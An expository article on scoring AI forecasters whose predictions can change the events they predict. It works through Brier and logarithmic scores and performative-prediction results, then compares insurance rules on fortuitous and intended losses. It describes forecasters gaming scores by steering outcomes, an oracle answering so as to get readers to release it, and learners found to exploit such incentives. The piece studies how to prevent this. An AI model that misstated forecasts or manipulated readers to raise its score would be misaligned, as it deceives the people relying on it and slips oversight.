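# Excluding self-influenced outcomes when scoring AI forecasters and oracles

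## How forecasts are scored, and the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services, economists, bookmakers and now AI systems make such forecasts. People usually judge these forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The score may determine a forecaster's pay or ranking. For an AI system, it may also be the training signal, the quantity that training is meant to increase.

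A forecaster can get a high score by knowing a lot about the event or by changing the event to fit the forecast. The second method is steering, whether or not anyone intended it. One possible response is to withhold the score for outcomes that the forecaster brought about. Scoring works well when steering is impossible, so that case shows most clearly what such a rule would have to fix.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

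Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to predict the weather, so they hedged or took to "playing the system". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a grading method that gave them no reason to do this.

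The answer was squared error. Write f for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, in the form that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give for yes-or-no events, is

S = −(f − y)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores −0.04 if it rains and −0.64 if it doesn't. Brier's original version has no minus sign and adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19, or −0.095 on the scale above. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by forecasting 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42, or −0.21.

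Now suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and considers stating some other number f. The score the forecaster expects is

−q(1 − f)² − (1 − q)f²

= −f² + 2qf − q

= −(f − q)² − q(1 − q)

In the last line, the first term is zero when f equals q and negative otherwise, and the second term does not contain f. Forecasters therefore get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of −0.24 from reporting 0.6, −0.28 from reporting 0.8 and −0.40 from reporting 1.

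Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The Brier score is strictly proper. The linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, looks natural but is not proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a score of 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1.

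The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln f if the event occurs and ln(1 − f) if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores about −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. The expected score is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f), and its slope, q/f − (1 − q)/(1 − f), is zero only at f = q, so this rule is also strictly proper. It penalises false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, since a forecast of 1 for something that fails to happen scores minus infinity. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large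 language models to predict text.

### McCarthy's assumption

In both derivations, q is fixed and the forecaster chooses only f. The remaining term in the Brier algebra, −q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It equals −0.25 for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who cannot affect q can ignore this term, but one who can has a reason to increase it, and the proof that honesty is best no longer holds for that forecaster.

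In a 1956 paper on the value of information, the computer scientist John McCarthy assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", as quoted by Boeken and colleagues. The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. McCarthy (1981) later explained the paper to the economist Martin Shubik, describing the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals the probabilities he actually holds. The assumption is almost harmless in that case, because neither the weatherman nor the person paying him has any real influence on the weather.

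In the same letter, McCarthy also considered a contractor whose own actions determine how a business turns out. He suggested a different remedy for this case, conjecturing that the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business. An AI forecaster that can influence the event it predicts is in the position of both the weatherman and the contractor.

Economists knew in the 1950s that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues cite 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon on forecasts that come out correct after people have reacted to them. Still, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the literature on scoring rules as largely dependent on the assumption that a prediction does not affect the outcome. It dates the corresponding worry about question-answering AI systems only to 2017. The current term for a prediction that changes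 the probability of what it predicts, "performative prediction", is from 2020.

### Two ways for the assumption to fail

A radio station forecasts heavy traffic on the ring road, so drivers take other routes and the road stays clear. This is influence through the forecast, where the event changes because people learn what the forecaster predicted.

The statistician Briggs, in *Company Stock And Bond Ratings*, gives an example of the other failure, in which the forecaster changes the event by some action other than the forecast. A man forecasts rain for Tucson and also owns a cloud-seeding company. He might earn an excellent score. Briggs remarks that a customer might sensibly pay him to make rain but should not pay much for the forecast.

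Keeping a forecast secret until after the event stops the forecast from influencing the outcome, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from influencing it in other ways. If a radio station withholds its traffic forecast until the evening, no driver changes route because of it. But a forecaster who predicts rain and then seeds the clouds can still make it rain, even if nobody has seen the forecast. Secrecy also makes the forecast useless to anyone who needed it before the event.

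The theory deals mainly with forecasts that affect the event because somebody reads them. Boeken et al. and Oesterheld et al. both treat the event's probability as depending on the stated forecast, which is reasonable for a forecaster who can influence the event only through the forecast. Most human forecasters are close to this. Someone who enters a forecasting tournament with questions on elections, inflation and hurricanes has no practical way to affect most of the outcomes.

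AI forecasters increasingly have the means to affect what they are scored on. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. From January to March 2026, the models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human direction, using web search, a store of notes and a tool for placing trades. They were ranked mainly by account value, which counts each open position at the price it would currently fetch. A model that drove up the price of a contract it already held would therefore rise in the ranking before anyone knew whether the event had happened.

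Zhang and colleagues argue that this could not happen in their trial, because the models' positions were too small relative to the market to materially move prices. They also capped any one market at 15% of an account and blocked every tool outside an approved list. Those are good reasons to trust that particular run, but they depend on the size of the accounts and the choice of tools. The paper describes real markets as ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". That is fair if the concern is a model that has memorised the test answers, but if the concern is a model that influences outcomes, it is true only while the models have small accounts and few tools. The markets on Kalshi included streaming rankings, political statements and rankings of AI models. A system with more money, or with permission to send messages, might affect some of these, and its account would not show whether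 it had profited by influencing the outcome or by predicting it.

A forecaster can also improve its score more by influencing the event through other actions than through the forecast itself. If the forecast is its only means of influence, the number it uses to influence the event is also the number that gets scored, and readers may respond weakly or do the opposite of what it wants. A forecaster with tools can state a number first and then do whatever makes it come true.

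### Why an oracle still has influence

If an AI forecaster could use its tools to affect the event, its designers can take the tools away. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses this proposal. An AI system restricted to answering questions is usually called an oracle. Its designers "box" it by leaving it a single output channel and no other way to affect the outside world.

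Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that even a perfectly boxed oracle still gives answers that people act on. Suppose investors ask an oracle which stock will do best next week, then buy the one it names. Their purchases raise the price, which makes the answer right. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI gives the probability of a bank run to readers who are deciding whether to withdraw their savings. In both examples, the oracle has no tools but can affect the outcome through its readers' actions.

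Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and deliberately assume a pessimistic case, in which at least one possible answer would lead readers to release the system, and release brings it the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward then gives that answer, whatever the question was. They admit that nobody knows how easily an answer could do this, but they adopt the assumption because a design that survives the worst case should survive milder ones. The ordinary problem requires only that readers take the answer seriously, which is the reason for building an oracle. It can arise without escape or superhuman persuasion. Boxing therefore prevents the oracle from influencing events through other actions, so far as the box holds, but doesn't reduce its influence through the forecast.

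### A concert that may sell out

A published forecast can raise or lower the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose the question is whether a concert will sell out, and the probability is 0.6 if nobody publishes a forecast. A high published forecast makes undecided fans buy at once. After a low one, they think they can wait, and some of them never buy.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, provides a simple formula for such a pull. If p is the probability without a forecast and f is the published forecast, the new probability is

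αf + (1 − α)p

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast draws the event towards itself. At α = 0 the forecast has no effect and McCarthy's assumption holds, at least as far as the forecast goes. For the concert let α be one half, an arbitrary value that keeps the sums easy. The probability of a sell-out is then 0.5f + 0.3. A published forecast of 0.8 raises it to 0.7, a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8, and a forecast of 0.2 lowers it to 0.4. A forecast of 0.6 leaves it at 0.6.

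The concert example is invented. Chan's own example for this formula is inflation, where a forecast of rising prices leads people to buy early, which helps to raise prices. Reactions can also move the outcome away from the forecast. Chan has a second formula for elections in which supporters of a sure winner stay at home and the margin narrows. Concert-goers might similarly not bother trying to buy tickets if they read that they were almost gone, but the example includes only the pull towards the forecast.

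A forecaster can also influence the event through other actions if it can use a ticket site and has a budget. It can state 0.99, buy the remaining seats and receive a Brier score of −0.0001, even if nobody else sees the forecast. The formula with α does not describe this case, because the probability now depends on the purchases.

### Reward without intention

An AI system can learn to steer outcomes without doing anything as deliberate as buying up seats. In outline, training runs the system on many questions, scores each output and adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjustment does not take into account why an output scored well. If forecasts that lean towards a sell-out score better because fans respond to them, training makes the system lean that way, just as it would if the lean reflected better knowledge of ticket sales.

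McCarthy's assumption is true when a language model learns to predict text that people wrote years ago, because the model cannot alter that text. The logarithmic score then works as intended. The assumption can fail when developers score a system on events that happen after people have read its output, or after it has acted. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this creates pressure to steer the world. They include the seemingly harmless practice of saving several versions of a predictor and keeping the one with the lowest error after release. The version that steers best can be kept even if no version has a goal. They use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that training produces and no designer specified.

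Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never enter the training signal. Such a predictor could still estimate what would happen if its own answer became public. They distinguish predicting an effect from choosing an answer for the sake of its effect, and they want a predictor that does only the first. They give a set of requirements and a mathematical argument, but a working system would still have to meet those requirements. Even so, their distinction is useful because it places the fault in the link between effect and reward, whereas a scoring rule that punished only bad intentions would miss a forecaster that steers events without any.

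Insurers face a similar problem, since a fire policy pays when a building burns and the owner can burn it. They exclude certain losses in advance, cancel some policies after the fact, and have limited time to challenge a policy or a claim. Similar rules might suit forecasters, though this is an inference from the analogy.

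## When ordinary scoring rewards a forecaster for changing the event

What a forecaster gains from steering depends on how strongly people react to the forecast and on which scoring rule is in use. For the concert, where the undisturbed probability p is 0.6 and α is one half, Chan's formula gives a true probability of

q = 0.5f + 0.3

The expected Brier score is −f² + 2qf − q. Substituting for q makes the squared terms cancel and leaves

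−0.30 + 0.10f

The score rises with f all the way, so the best forecast is 1. The expected score is minus the sum of the two costs in the middle columns:

| Published forecast f | True probability q | Cost of being wrong, (f − q)² | Uncertainty of the event, q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
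| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

The honest forecast is 0.6, which is still correct after everyone has read it. If the forecaster says 1 instead, the concert sells out 80% of the time. The forecaster's expected score then falls by 0.04 because the forecast is inaccurate, but rises by 0.08 because the event is easier to predict, for a net gain of 0.04. The forecast with the highest expected score is therefore false, and it also changes the event.

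An outsider could detect this over many similar concerts, because only four in five of those the forecaster called certain to sell out would do so. But if pay or training depends on the average score, the steering forecaster still outscores an honest one. The gain is small compared with the roughly 0.24 the forecaster could get by buying the remaining seats, but publishing a number requires no budget or tools.

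The Brier score rewards pushing an event towards whichever outcome was already more likely, whether or not anyone wants a full hall. If the undisturbed probability were 0.4, the best forecast would be 0, which would lower the true probability to 0.2. If the undisturbed probability were exactly 0.5, every forecast would have the same expected score.

How far the best forecast is from the honest one depends on α. At α = 0.25, the best forecast for the concert is 0.65, which makes the true probability 0.6125 and gains only 0.00125 over the honest forecast. The best forecast rises to 0.8 at α = 0.4 and is 1 from about α = 0.44 upward. The logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for false certainty, and under it the best forecast at α = 0.5 is about 0.82, with a true probability of about 0.71.

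### Chan's result and the proposed remedy

Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this fault. Unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, a forecaster who states p can gain by moving the forecast slightly. The rate of gain is α times the difference between p's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. For the concert that is 0.5 × (−0.16 + 0.36), or 0.10, as in the formula above.

Whether the best forecast is bolder or more cautious than p depends on how people react. In Chan's election formula, an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, so the best forecast is more cautious. Chan compared three strictly proper rules, the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, and found that none always stayed closest to p. A designer who doesn't know how readers will react therefore has no safe choice among them.

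Chan then adds an audit, in which someone investigates the forecaster and penalizes misreporting. Suppose the expected penalty for the concert forecast is k(f − 0.6)². The best forecast becomes 0.6 + 0.05/k, which is 0.65 for k = 1 and 0.605 for k = 10. No finite k brings it down to exactly 0.6, because the expected penalty for a small enough lie is always less than the reward gained by steering.

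The proposed remedy is to stop rewarding accuracy. Chan's class of rules gives a constant score regardless of the forecast or outcome, but keeps the audit. The forecaster can then affect only the expected penalty, which is smallest when f = p. For a human expert, this amounts to a fixed salary with sanctions for misreporting.

Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The penalty formula also assumes that the chance of failing an audit grows with the forecast's distance from p. This presupposes knowledge of p, but a wrong forecast may look just as plausible as a right one. An auditor who knew p would have little need for a forecaster. A constant score gives experts no reward for finding out about concerts, so the remedy suits only experts who already know the answer.

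Another difficulty is that the remedy rewards forecasters for stating the probability that would hold if nobody published a forecast. That number is accurate only if publishing it does not affect the event, as with the concert. In Chan's election formula with p = 0.8, publishing 0.8 lowers the true probability to 0.69, and the only forecast that remains correct after people read it is about 0.73.

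### Why the best forecast is rarely accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the specific formulas and let the true probability be any function q(f) of the published forecast f. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that q(f) = f. They ask how often a forecaster that maximises its expected score will report a fixed point.

The answer comes from a general description of proper scoring rules. Let G(f) be the expected score of a forecast f that is correct. For the Brier score, G(f) = −f(1 − f), which is lowest at one half and rises towards 0 and 1. Under a strictly proper rule G always curves upwards, and the expected score of a forecast f when the true probability is q is

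G(f) + G′(f)(q − f)

where G′ is the slope of G. If q depends on f, a small increase in f changes the expected score at the rate

G″(f)(q − f) + G′(f)q′(f)

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the truth. The second is the reward for steering, and it is the product of how much the event reacts, q′, and how much better the score is for a more predictable event, G′. At the best forecast, unless that is 0 or 1, the two terms cancel, so

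f − q = q′(f) × G′(f) / G″(f)

At a fixed point the left-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is zero there only if small changes in the forecast don't affect the event's probability, or if G is flat, which for the Brier score happens only at one half. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 when the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, they also construct a reaction that damps the forecast's influence and has no other fixed point, yet gives some false forecast a higher expected score than the fixed point.

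The same equation limits the error. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the best forecast can be wrong by at most half the steepest slope of q. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times that slope. For the concert, where the slope is 0.5, the Brier score has a limit of 0.25 and an actual error of 0.20. For the logarithmic score, the limit and the actual error are both about 0.11.

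A designer can shrink the error by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. For the exponential function G(f) = e^(Kf), the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, so a large K keeps the best forecast close to the true probability. With K = 25, the best forecast for the concert is 0.64 and the true probability is 0.62.

However, the rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. The penalty for a small error is proportional to G″, so with K = 25 the penalty for the same error is more than 60 times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half, and about 270,000 times as large near three quarters as near one quarter. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI system trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small. They prove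 that every rule with similarly tight limits has this defect.

Even this option, with its drawbacks, is unavailable for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Under any proper scoring rule, the outcome can respond to the forecast in ways that make the forecast with the highest expected score inaccurate. When the forecast's influence is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to the influence. So for a question such as which of five candidates will win, no proper scoring rule keeps forecasts that influence the outcome approximately honest in all cases.

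Oesterheld and colleagues simulated that harder case with five outcomes, the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, of which 948 were solved within the time limit. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the stated list of probabilities and the true one. The average error was 0.10, and the worst quarter of cases exceeded 0.138. The error depended more on the fixed point's location than on how strongly the forecast influenced the event, and it was larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities for all outcomes. Errors of several percentage points are therefore common in the model, but because the reactions were random, these figures are not estimates for real readers.

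### Two meanings of the best prediction

So far "best" has meant the highest expected score with the forecast's own effect counted in. Machine-learning researchers have a name for this and for its main rival. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors introduced both ideas in 2020, and Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, restates them. A prediction is performatively optimal if it does best when each candidate is judged on the outcomes that it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it did bring about, no other prediction would have done better. Writing S(f, q) for the expected score of forecast f when the true probability is q:

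- f is optimal if it maximises S(f, q(f)).
- f* is stable if f = f* maximises S(f, q(f*)), with q(f*) held fixed.

In the concert example, the optimal forecast of 1 is not stable. It makes the true probability 0.8, and at that probability a forecast of 0.8 would have scored −0.16 instead of −0.20. A forecast of 0.6 is stable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

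A designer who wants honest forecasts can therefore change what the system optimises without changing the scoring rule. The simplest procedure is repeated retraining, in which the system publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. If the first concert forecast is 1, the next ones are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625, and they continue towards 0.6. At each step the system ignores how its next forecast will change the event's frequency. The forecasts are certain to converge if the slope of q stays below 1, but otherwise they may not.

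Small-step training can do the same, but the result depends on how the trainer chooses each step, even with the same scoring rule. Suppose that after each concert the trainer nudges f in the direction that would have improved the Brier score for the outcome that occurred. The average nudge is 2(q − f), which is zero at the fixed point. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning instead try out different forecasts, let each one affect the outcome, and reinforce those that scored well. The average nudge is then the slope of the whole expected score, 2(q − f) + α(2f − 1). For the concert this equals 0.10 at every forecast, so training moves f to 1.

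Two other arrangements lead to fixed points. One is to judge the system by its regret, meaning its score compared with that of an expert scored on the same events, including any effects the system's forecasts had on them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, that average regret goes to zero if and only if average forecasting error does. The other is a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the price much. In their model, such a market settles close to a fixed point.

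### When more than one forecast is honest

In the concert example the fixed point happens to equal the undisturbed probability, so an honest forecast leaves the event as it was. That is a property of Chan's formula. The newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run shows how an honest forecast can do a great deal. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the probability of a run is

q = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

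The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper prints 0.1, depositors stay calm and the probability of a bank run is 0.1. If it prints 0.9, enough of them withdraw their savings to make the probability 0.9. The expected Brier scores at the three fixed points are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. A forecaster that gives 0.9 instead of 0.6 improves its expected score by 0.15 by making a bank run more likely, even though either forecast would be accurate.

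Among fixed points, a strictly proper rule never gives the highest expected score to one that lies between two others. For the bank, the Brier score gives the calm outcome and the panic the same expected score. The exponential rule from above gives 0.9 a higher expected score, since its G rises with f. Under the Brier score, a forecaster free to be slightly wrong would do better than at either fixed point by reporting 1, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and has an expected score of −0.054.

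Repeated retraining settles at the fixed point 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and at 0.9 from any above 0.6, regardless of which fixed point scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the result depends on accidents such as the starting point, and nothing is optimising it. They seem right about the incentive, but depositors would still be worse off if their bank's forecaster started at 0.65 and so settled at 0.9.

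The opposite problem, that no forecast is correct, can arise if readers' reactions change abruptly. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic forecast for which no single number can be correct, because policymakers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast passes one half. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get round this by randomising. In his example, an event has probability f + 0.01 when the forecast f is at most one half, and f − 0.01 when f is higher, so no forecast equals the probability it produces. But a forecaster that chooses at random between one half and a number just above it will be right on average, and will pass practically any test of its calibration (whether events happen as often as it forecasts).

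Those forecasts are also close to useless, with an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A flat forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as be calibrated. Much of the research aims to use influence rather than exclude it. A school that predicts which pupils will struggle, for example, wants the prediction to change what happens to them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already moved the goal from stable predictions to optimal ones, because stable predictions can be far from optimal, and identified conditions under which the optimum is easy to compute. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) kept stability as the goal and extended the theory to neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal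 settings.

Optimality is the wrong goal for a question-answering system. In Perdomo's example, 0 and 1 are equally good forecasts but bring about opposite events, and squared error doesn't measure which event is better for the people concerned. Perdomo notes that designers could choose a loss that favours a particular outcome. The system would then steer openly towards a stated goal, which may be right for a school, but it would no longer be a forecaster. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the commercial version, in which firms with enough influence over a population use predictive models to move it towards whatever is most profitable.

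### Learning systems that find the incentive

A trained system may not act on an incentive that exists mathematically. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws this distinction and tests it. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later face. An incentive to cause this shift is present if doing so would improve performance, and hidden if the training method behaves as though the incentive were absent. A seemingly innocent change to the method can reveal a hidden incentive.

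Their simplest test asks a system to predict two numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction is always zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number on the next round. This overstatement adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces the error in the next. It is a small-scale version of the concert example, except that the benefit arrives one round later.

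Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test and made honest predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They changed nothing else, including the measure of error. Large populations often failed the test, because a learner that happened to overstate had easier numbers to predict and was copied more often. This supports Bengio and colleagues' warning about keeping whichever version of a predictor has the lowest error after release.

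A second test used a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next round. The learners were supposed to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced failures. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and uses no population. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. A system that tends to repeat its actions is often cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrives, so it wrongly credits that reward to its current action.

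Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It brought both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent replacement. It did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and drove some types of user away faster. These extra changes appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not find the incentive. The researchers built these toy environments to contain the incentive, and the learners were tiny by current standards.

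### Language models

Developers now train language models on the scores analysed above. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to state a probability for each event, with the negative Brier score as its reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) did much the same with forecasting agents that call tools and revise their forecasts over several dates. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained models on five proper scoring rules. All five reward honesty equally in theory, but the resulting models differed in calibration and in which probabilities they used. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

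Turtel and colleagues used events that had already happened, which no forecast could alter, so their results provide no evidence about steering. They do show that the choice among proper scoring rules matters in practice even without steering.

Extreme forecasts are poor evidence of steering by themselves. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. A forecaster steering the concert would also forecast 100%, but this drift probably has another cause. The paper treats it as a sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and recommends remedies such as ending training early. To detect steering, an investigator would have to compare events that could react to the forecast with events that could not.

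The conditions for steering are closer to being met when the event is still in the future. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a system called FutureWorld, which lets a model gather evidence on open questions and rewards it after they resolve. Whether such training would teach steering depends on how forecasts are compared and what the model can do besides forecast. The survey names GRPO as one of the methods in use, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all the sampled forecasts are scored against the one real outcome, none gets separate credit for moving it, and the comparison resembles the harmless nudge of 2(q − f). If each forecast goes to different readers and produces its own outcome, the comparison includes the forecast's effect, and the push towards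 1 returns. A model with tools could be rewarded for steering even with a shared outcome, since an attempt that buys the seats and also forecasts a sell-out will beat attempts that forecast 0.6. These are inferences from how the method works, not experimental results.

Language models can influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in its finance test, participants in the AI groups were more likely to reverse a belief and to commit money than participants given flip cards. However, the test didn't involve a model scored on predicting that behaviour.

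No known experiment combines the two. Such an experiment would need a language model trained on a proper score, readers whose reactions change the outcome, and a comparison group that never sees the forecast. Simulated readers following Chan's formula would be enough for a first attempt. A model that has learned to steer the outcome should state a probability of nearly 1 for the concert when readers see its forecast, and about 0.6 when they don't. Measured values of α are also missing. Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues assume how strongly people react and do not measure it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses intervention tests to detect whether predictions change outcomes at all, which any measurement of α would have to establish first.

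## How insurers refuse to pay for losses the insured brings about

Insurance, like a scoring rule, can reward people for influencing an event. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to be careful with candles than one without it, and a homeowner who would rather have the payout than the house has a reason to start a fire.

Insurers call this effect moral hazard. Pantin's *What Can't Be Insured* defines it as the tendency of insurance to reduce people's incentives to prevent or limit losses. The extra losses raise premiums, so careful customers pay for careless ones and some people can no longer afford cover. A 1923 New Hampshire case involved a crash by a reckless driver. When a passenger had protested earlier, the driver had answered that there was no need to worry because of the insurance.

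Insurers usually pay for losses caused by carelessness but not for arson. In *A Unified Theory of Insurance Risk*, Martinez (2013) explains the rules that limit payment in terms of what the two sides agreed to. An insurer sets its price from the probability of loss among many similar customers. It expects the insured (the person a policy protects) to be a "passive player" who waits to see whether a loss occurs. An insured who changes the probability is playing with "loaded dice". McCarthy assumed that a forecaster could not influence the event. On Martinez's view, an insurer assumes much the same about its customer and may refuse to pay if the assumption is false.

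### Losses that happen by chance

The most general rule is that a loss must be fortuitous, meaning that it happens by chance. This applies even to "all risk" policies, which cover any cause of loss they do not specifically exclude. Cozen and Bennett (1985), in *Fortuity*, trace the rule to *British & Foreign Marine Insurance v. Gaunt*, a 1921 House of Lords case. Fresh water had damaged a buyer's insured wool on its way from Patagonia to Europe. The buyer won because the evidence pointed to an accident. But the judges added that an all-risk policy covered, in Lord Sumner's words, "a risk, not a certainty", and did not cover ordinary wear, natural decay or damage that the owner inflicted.

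Five years later an American judge, Augustus Hand, applied the rule to two boilers on the steamship *El Mundo*. One burst during a pressure test, and the insurer had to pay for it. The other passed the test but leaked seriously seven months later. Hand could not tell whether hidden defects or ordinary wear had cracked it, so he could not call the damage fortuitous, and the insurer owed nothing.

Whether a loss counts as chance depends on what the parties know. Under a definition that Martinez quotes, even a ship that has already sunk can be a fortuitous loss if neither party has heard about it. If the buyer has heard, the sinking is a known loss, and the insurer can refuse to pay. In *Two Pesos v. Gulf Insurance* (1995), a Texas court rejected a company's claim because the company already knew about the risk of liability when it obtained the policy.

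The same reasoning applies to a loss in progress, which has begun but is not complete when the policy starts. In 2003 a federal court in Texas said that people could not claim on insurance they had bought while knowingly doing things they might be held liable for.

Martinez argues that a known loss is a problem because the insurer hasn't priced it. If both sides know about the loss, they can still make a valid contract. The standard example is the MGM Grand hotel, whose owners bought insurance for a fire that had already happened. The loss was certain, but its final cost and payment date were not, so the insurer still took on risk.

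### Insurable interest

Insurers also require the buyer to have an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer would lose something if the insured event occurred. Parliament first imposed this rule in 1746, for marine insurance. People had been insuring ships and cargoes in which they had no stake, which the Act called a "mischievous kind of gaming or wagering". Parliament also wanted to stop people from destroying cargo for the insurance money. If a ship sinks, an owner who insured it for its value gains little, but a stranger with a policy on it gains the whole payment.

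An insurable interest reduces the temptation to cause a loss but does not remove it. Family members usually have an insurable interest in one another's lives, but some still kill for the insurance money. Courts therefore refuse payment to a beneficiary who murders the insured. A Colorado court did so in *Bernstein v. Rosenthal* (1983) even though no criminal court had convicted the beneficiary.

Scholars disagree about why the law requires an insurable interest. Many emphasise the ban on gambling. Martinez prefers the explanation that a buyer without an interest is a greater risk to the insurer, but reports that two textbook writers, Jerry and Richmond, think insurers are good at policing this risk themselves.

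### Harm "expected or intended" by the insured

Liability insurance pays what the insured owes other people for injuring them or damaging their property. Standard American policies exclude harm that is "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Insurers added the reference to the insured's standpoint because earlier policies excluded only harm "caused intentionally", and some courts had judged this from the victim's point of view. Victims rarely expect to be injured, so under that reading the exclusion applied to almost nothing.

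Courts still disagree about the newer wording, and Pantin describes three readings, which often lead to different results when a practical joke goes wrong. Suppose someone pulls away a guest's chair and the guest breaks a hip. The joker might have wanted only to embarrass the guest, without foreseeing any injury, or might have wanted to bruise the guest.

| Reading | When the insurer can refuse | Joker meant to embarrass | Joker meant to bruise |
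|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (minority) | The harm was a natural and probable result of the act | Probably no payment | No payment |
| Narrow subjective (minority) | The insured's purpose was to cause this kind of injury | Payment | Probably payment |
| Intermediate (majority) | The insured meant to cause some injury, or knew that injury was highly likely | Payment | No payment |

The Supreme Court of Arizona stated the majority reading in *Farmers Insurance v. Vagnozzi* (1983), which is that an insured who means to hurt someone loses cover even if the injury is of a different kind from the one intended. States differ on how likely the harm must seem. Maine's highest court requires the insured to have foreseen it as practically certain.

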